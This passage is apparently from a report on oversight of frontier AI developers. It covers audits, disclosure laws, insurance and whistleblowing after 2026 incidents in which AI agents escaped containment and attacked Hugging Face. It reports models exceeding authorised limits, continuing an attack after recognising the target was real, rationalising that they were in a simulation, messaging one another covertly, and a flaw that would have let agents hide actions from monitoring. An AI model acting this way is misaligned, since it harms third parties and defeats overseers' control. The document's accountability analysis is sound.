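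Shelving a model is potentially a larger sacrifice. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped plans for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up sales because of a fault that customers hadn't yet seen. A careless company would have been least likely to copy this of all OpenAI's responses. But OpenAI was under investigation, and another escape, this time by a model it had sold to the public, could have harmed it far more than a late launch. It would help to know whether OpenAI's staff still use the model, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

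Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. In a post on 31 August, it said it had also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on, for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it gave no estimate of what this cost. Delaying tests can hold up a release, but Anthropic launched new models in September, so the commercial cost was probably modest.

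Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a stop that a company has actually used, and OpenAI can now point to several. But OpenAI's public summary of the Hugging Face attack doesn't say who ordered the training pause. The foundation's safety committee exists for cases where OpenAI's managers don't want to stop. Unless the committee ordered at least one of these stops, they show only that the managers can stop when they want to.

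Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved and published their own report on the same day as the company's. In October they disclosed that an earlier pilot review had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified the fixes. When Anthropic disclosed its incidents in July, it was discussing an independent review with METR, and a month later it was still planning one.

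OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, with internet access barred. Before restarting, it had teams of its own agents try to break out, and it fixed the flaws they found. The test was demanding, but OpenAI designed it, ran it and decided that it had passed. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days later. The Straits Times' report of the restart doesn't mention GPT-6.1 Astra.

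According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly concluded that stopping the July incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. This limits how much credit the companies should get for these pauses, since the models they stopped were still controllable.

### Whether the rankings predicted any of this

The summer's ranking put Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. These were also the four companies with known incidents, so high scores did not go with fewer of them. Part of the reason is that these companies build some of the most capable models and put them through hard tests. Detection bias may explain some of the rest.

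The scores were a little better at predicting how the companies would respond. Anthropic had the highest overall score and the best grade for sharing information (B+), and it was the only one of the top three to publish its own incidents before anyone else did. OpenAI's record was mixed, which is consistent with its C. But Google, which had the same B− for sharing information as OpenAI, kept quiet for seven weeks, and Meta, with a D+, made its disclosure before Google did.

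Four companies are too few to prove much. Even random scores would have a 1 in 24 chance of putting all four in the right order, and the index's scores didn't put them in that order. The result is consistent with the index being a weak guide to conduct or no guide at all.

One specific criticism in the index was a better guide than the grades. The institute had told OpenAI to do earlier assessments of the dangers of using its models internally, and OpenAI had built the main model in the Hugging Face attack purely for internal research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had a C+ for risk assessment, so the grade did not distinguish OpenAI from the other two, but anyone who had read the reviewers' comments on OpenAI would have known to examine its internal use of models.

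### Self-interest, and the companies' replies

Critics attribute the companies' caution to self-interest. In August OpenAI asked California to extend its AI law to models still in training, after opposing an earlier version. The journalist Pranav Dixit, quoted by The Next Web, said this lets OpenAI claim its unreleased models are frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, says stricter rules would burden smaller competitors and could give OpenAI a protective "moat". OpenAI itself had warned California a year earlier that large firms could absorb such costs more easily than new ones.

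Kimura also thinks the rules may be needed, and sees no contradiction. A rule requiring companies to monitor models in training would protect people whatever OpenAI's motive for supporting it, so an assessor doesn't have to settle what that motive is. An assessor can learn more from the timing, because Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks on 3 August, 18 days before OpenAI made its request. Nathan Calvin, who follows OpenAI's lobbying and has often criticised it, welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release.

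Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, complained that some companies now asking for regulation had recently tried to overturn most state AI laws. The companies could reasonably reply that the summer's events changed their minds. They could support that reply by backing the same rules next year, when the attacks are no longer in the news.

The suspicion about Anthropic concerns its stock market listing. It disclosed its first three incidents 112 days before it listed, when it had strong reason to look like the responsible company. In the announcement, it listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, all of them relevant but also favourable to Anthropic. It said that it had found the incidents itself, that its models had used a connection left open by mistake, that the test set-up was more at fault than the models, and that its newest model had stopped by itself.

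But the same announcement contained facts that a company interested only in its image would have left out. One older model carried on in all four of its runs after recognising that it was attacking a real company. Another worked out that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be frank, because it was about to sell shares to the public. The fourth incident became public in September, after a researcher had resigned over safety. Knowing when Anthropic discovered it would help to show whether the company was as prompt in disclosing it.

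A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that voluntary pauses would spread, because only the leading companies are in a position to ease off. "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" the employee asked. The employee was one of 1,134 people in the industry who had asked Washington for a way to slow the race, and still thought after OpenAI's pause that government needed to step in.

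## Audits, legal duties and reports from employees

Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 incidents came from the companies that caused them. Auditors, disclosure laws and employees who speak up could all provide more information. For each, it helps to ask who sees what, who can demand an answer, and what happens to a company that gives a bad answer.

### What an auditor can see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts check developers' safety and security claims against confidential evidence, such as training logs, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They don't think public disclosure is enough, because companies have good reasons to keep some details secret and most readers couldn't interpret them. They describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

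| Level | How long it takes | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, from outside, plus a few internal documents about it | Secret training runs, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Several systems, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
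| AAL-3 | Years | Every model, and any process or decision they ask about | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. They thought that with the methods of early 2026, AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 impossible. The costs are loose estimates, but even $5 million a year would be less than a ten-thousandth of Anthropic's revenue, so a leading developer can't plausibly refuse an audit because of its price. The risk of leaks is a better excuse, especially if the auditors also work for the developer's rivals.

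An accurate audit of one system can still mislead readers about the company. A developer has many models at once, including research versions that it never sells, and an auditor who tests only the main product learns nothing about the others. OpenAI's public products could have passed an AAL-1 audit in June 2026, a month before an unreleased model helped attack Hugging Face. A finding can also go out of date within days if the developer gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and each finding to lapse when the facts behind it change.

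Better access won't fix weak tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says testing gets less accurate as systems get more complex, and calls testing several agents together "a mess". An auditor can more reliably check whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. According to Gomez and colleagues, there was little evidence in late 2025 that outside checks covered this.

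### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. Several of the paper's 45 or so contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from more demand for audits. The concern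 about payment still seems sound, since most of these proposals would make such organisations' work harder.

The best evidence on how to make auditors more reliable comes from pollution audits. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different system at some plants, where auditors were assigned at random, were paid from a central fund and knew that their readings might be rechecked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment mattered by itself. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model is deceiving its developer.

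### How far the companies have let evaluators in

In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture therefore doesn't meet a condition that a group of evaluators had proposed in an open letter, which was that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses.

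Anthropic's agreement with METR, which it announced on 15 October, is much better. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

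Only METR has these terms. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
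| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It covers one training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It has six weeks, and can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects are useful. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, whereas the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says access can include source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

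But the assessors have less access than an employee, who can follow a worrying lead into another department. OpenAI decides which staff Apollo may interview. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can approve the members of some teams. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own announcements support the point about access.) Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

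So far, Anthropic has kept most of its promise with one evaluator and OpenAI has kept part of its promise with four. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the largest banks, but those officials belong to an authority that can fine a bank or restrict its business. METR can ask questions and publish what it finds, but any further action is up to Anthropic's board, its customers or a government.

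### What the laws require

A law can compel companies to answer questions even if they would never invite an evaluator in. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and the EU's AI Act also covers it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same group | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
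| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Outside audits | Developers must explain how they use outside assessors | Much the same | The code expects outside evaluation in most cases, and the European Commission can test a model itself |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

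The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois' SB 315 with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Next Web describes New York's and Illinois' requirements as stronger than California's, and reports that OpenAI supported both.

Fines differ far more than deadlines do. At its recent rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes. Three per cent of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion, a significant sum even for a very rich company. The EU's rules also cover models trained with a tenth of the computing power. The Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old, though, so an assessor should look for its first demands for documents before assuming it will use those powers.

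According to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the public gets a company's safety framework and a report on each new model. California's Office of Emergency Services gets incident reports and regular assessments of the catastrophic risk from models that the company uses internally. From January 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual report on the incidents. Only the attorney general can seek a fine under the law.

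### Two tests of California's law

SB 53 had its first test within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage at that level, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so if the group is right, OpenAI broke the law.

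OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. But *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and used the safety report released with the model to explain what the wording meant. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its staff. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation Encode helped to draft SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

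The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no fine or ruling has become public. In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Even without a ruling, the Codex dispute shows a weakness in the law. A company writes its own framework and can change it, so it is safest from prosecution if it makes few or vague promises. OpenAI would have had a stronger defence if it had clarified its wording weeks before the release, when it couldn't yet know exactly which reading would suit it.

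The second test was the July attack on Hugging Face, which didn't trigger SB 53's reporting rules. The law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and a person is killed or injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured
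- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls

Nobody was hurt in July, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The last category comes closest, but the law counts such deception only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents could therefore break into another company without OpenAI having to tell the state. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls the omission a mistake in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

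EU law might have had a similar gap. Its duties apply to models that a developer puts on the European market, and OpenAI never planned to sell the main model in the attack. A better rule would require a report whenever an AI system gets into someone else's computers without permission, even if the model isn't for sale and no one is hurt.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state is asking a court to order changes at OpenAI and take any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*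 (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint once, the two OpenAI defendants would together owe about $400,000, so the court order would matter much more than the fine.

The lawsuit also shows how hard it can be to get information from a company. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. According to the complaint, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company replied with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and is being singled out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on either side's claims.

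OpenAI has a point about being singled out. The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself, and a rival that never searched its records would have given Bonta less to use. If companies learn from this case that disclosure leads to lawsuits, they may search less. Compulsory reporting would make them less tempted to do so, provided hiding an incident carried a larger penalty than having one.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

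A developer that is liable for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even where no regulator has written a rule, but this incentive is weaker when the harm could exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets could spend $400 million on better containment that would cut the chance of a $500 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points. The expected benefit to society is $1 billion, so the containment is worth buying. But the company can lose only $50 billion, so its own expected benefit is $100 million. That is less than the containment costs, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

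Now suppose the law requires the company to buy $300 billion of insurance. The containment would reduce the insurer's expected payout by $600 million, so the insurer could offer a discount of, say, $500 million to a company that installed it. The company would save $100 million after paying for the containment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes this as one of several ways insurers can make their customers more careful. Insurers can also inspect customers, refuse to cover reckless ones, and pay for safety research.

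Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else pays for the accident. Insurers sometimes underprice premiums to win customers, or encourage customers to comply superficially and keep damaging information out of writing. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because customers can punish a bad product by leaving.

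Trout therefore proposes requiring developers to insure only against catastrophes, preferably with one specialised insurer that they own together. Each developer would then lose money if another had an accident, so it would have a reason to insist on inspections. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement, in which all must contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Trout would ban developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, because the money would never leave the company.

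The example depends on somebody knowing that the containment cuts the risk by 0.2 points, and nobody can yet measure AI risk that precisely. It also depends on an insurer that can pay out $300 billion, which would probably need a government behind it. Insurance doesn't help if the accident leaves nobody alive to make a claim, so Trout's argument is strongest for accidents that are terrible but survivable, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals across a country. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although he says it didn't fund the research.

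Decision-makers can also be sued personally. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harms that the state attributes to ChatGPT, and its complaint seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The state later asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless outsiders oversaw it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a judge agreed, the lawsuit could lead to the kind of compulsory oversight that legislators have so far avoided.

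### What employees can say

Employees see things an auditor might never think to ask about. In May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed agents leaving messages for one another, weeks before anyone outside the company had reason to worry. But employees depend on the company for their pay, their shares and often their next reference.

Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts required staff to stay silent after they left and let the company take back their stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Sam Altman dropped these terms after public criticism and said he wanted current and former employees to feel comfortable raising concerns. If people who left OpenAI before then stayed silent, their silence is therefore very poor evidence that they had nothing to report.

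SB 53 now forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the power to investigate. An engineer on another team who reports something alarming, or a safety researcher who takes a concern to METR, has much less protection.

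This gap may already have mattered. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to working with outside assessors.

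Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages, and a company needs to stop staff from leaking its secrets. OpenAI could help settle the matter by letting somebody independent compare the messages with its rules. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they make the terms of the November agreements more important. If OpenAI chooses whom Apollo interviews, and those people have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, they may not tell Apollo everything it needs to know.

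### Resignations and open letters

The people who speak out are an unrepresentative sample of those who know how a company handles safety. If 99 per cent of staff at a company of 5,000 think the managers are careful, 50 still don't, and any one of them could write a resignation letter that millions of people read. Some will have lost an argument, a promotion or a job. Valuable shares also discourage people with real concerns from leaving or speaking, so staff may be quiet because the company is careful or because they have too much money at stake.

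Jan Leike, who led an OpenAI safety team, resigned in 2024 and said the team hadn't received the computing power it had been promised. He then joined Anthropic, a competitor, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*. That gave him a possible motive to criticise OpenAI, but his claim was specific enough to check. OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of its computing power to safety and could have answered him by publishing how much it had used, but Altman repeated the promise instead.

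A resignation is more persuasive when the employee gives up money by leaving. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 warning that AI could kill everyone, left before his shares had vested. He probably gave up a good deal of money, since a very large stock market listing was approaching. This is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right, because colleagues with the same information stayed and a sincere person can misjudge a risk.

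Current employees can also be useful witnesses. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project, demanding their communications about the company and its critics. OpenAI said it was looking for links to Elon Musk, who was suing it, while Encode's Nathan Calvin called it intimidation. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Joshua Achiam, then head of mission alignment at OpenAI, criticised the company publicly "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He had no new employer to please. Critics are also usually easier to believe when they concede something to the other side, and Achiam granted that OpenAI had a legitimate reason to take part in debates over AI regulation and that Musk was "out to get us".

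Signing an open letter such as 2026's "Pacing the Frontier" is less of a sacrifice than resigning, especially when many others sign. The Next Web counted 1,134 AI insiders who asked Washington that July for a way to slow the race. Tom's Guide cites a documentary's estimate that 20,000 people are working towards AGI. If that is about right, less than 6 per cent of them signed. The letter shows that worry about the race isn't confined to a few eccentrics. It doesn't show what the rest think, because some will have disagreed, some will have been afraid to sign and some will never have seen it.

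For judging one company, a single document or a first-hand account of a specific decision is more useful than a long list of signatures. An assessor can check a claim like "The test on 27 June set off an alarm and we carried on" against records, but not one like "The culture has changed." An assessor should give a claim more weight when several people who don't work together describe the same event, and should ask the company for the record that would disprove it.

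### What could work in China or in a classified project

All these checks depend on somebody being free to publish, sue or resign without going to prison. That freedom is limited both in China and in a secret American weapons programme.

| Check | In China | In a classified American project | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Possible with the state's approval, but auditors couldn't safely publish bad news | Possible if the auditors have security clearances | Inspectors who report to someone outside the project |
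| Legal duty to report | The state can impose one easily | SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity, and the EU excludes military use | A duty to report to the legislature or the national leadership |
| Liability and insurance | Courts are unlikely to rule against a favoured project | The government can often block a case by invoking secrecy | Career penalties for hiding an accident |
| Employees speaking out | Dangerous | Illegal if they reveal secrets to the public | A protected route around their own managers |

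Outsiders already have trouble assessing Chinese developers. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the documentation didn't mention any safety testing before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the company might have tested the model without saying so. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, foreign researchers can download a model and test it without permission. This is an advantage over a closed American model, but such testing comes too late to prevent a release and reveals nothing about what DeepSeek runs internally.

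Chinese whistleblowers have occasionally succeeded, but most accidents will go unreported in a country that relies on a few people's courage to reveal them. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, revealed that Beijing's hospitals had far more SARS cases than the government admitted. His account reached the foreign press, and within weeks the health minister and the mayor of Beijing had lost their posts. The authorities detained him after he criticised the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. In January 2020 police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan who had warned colleagues about a new virus.

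China's leaders could get better information without allowing a free press. They could have inspectors from a different ministry repeat a laboratory's tests, choose the inspectors at random as in Gujarat, and punish concealment more severely than accidents. The regime would have good reason to do this if it feared losing control of an AI system. Foreigners would still have to take its word for the results unless China and the United States agreed to something like AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues designed partly for checking an agreement between the two countries. They thought AAL-4 might be possible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

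Democracies have more practice at supervising secret work, with mixed results. An American intelligence employee can take a complaint to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from inside, and then to the intelligence committees of Congress. This process depends on the officials who handle the complaints, and President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in his first week back in office in January 2025.

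Government testers could supply some of the technical skill. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. The government testers at first thought nobody could exploit them, but then combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. Testers with that ability and the right clearances could examine a military model just as well, though they would be reporting on a project that their president wanted.

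The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, offers a better model for overseeing classified AI projects. Its experts have security clearances and inspect the plants that make and maintain American nuclear warheads. The board can't shut a plant, but it can publish recommendations without revealing secrets, and the energy secretary has to accept or reject them in public. A similar board could inspect a classified AI project and tell Congress whether the project had run the tests and who, if anyone, had overruled the results.
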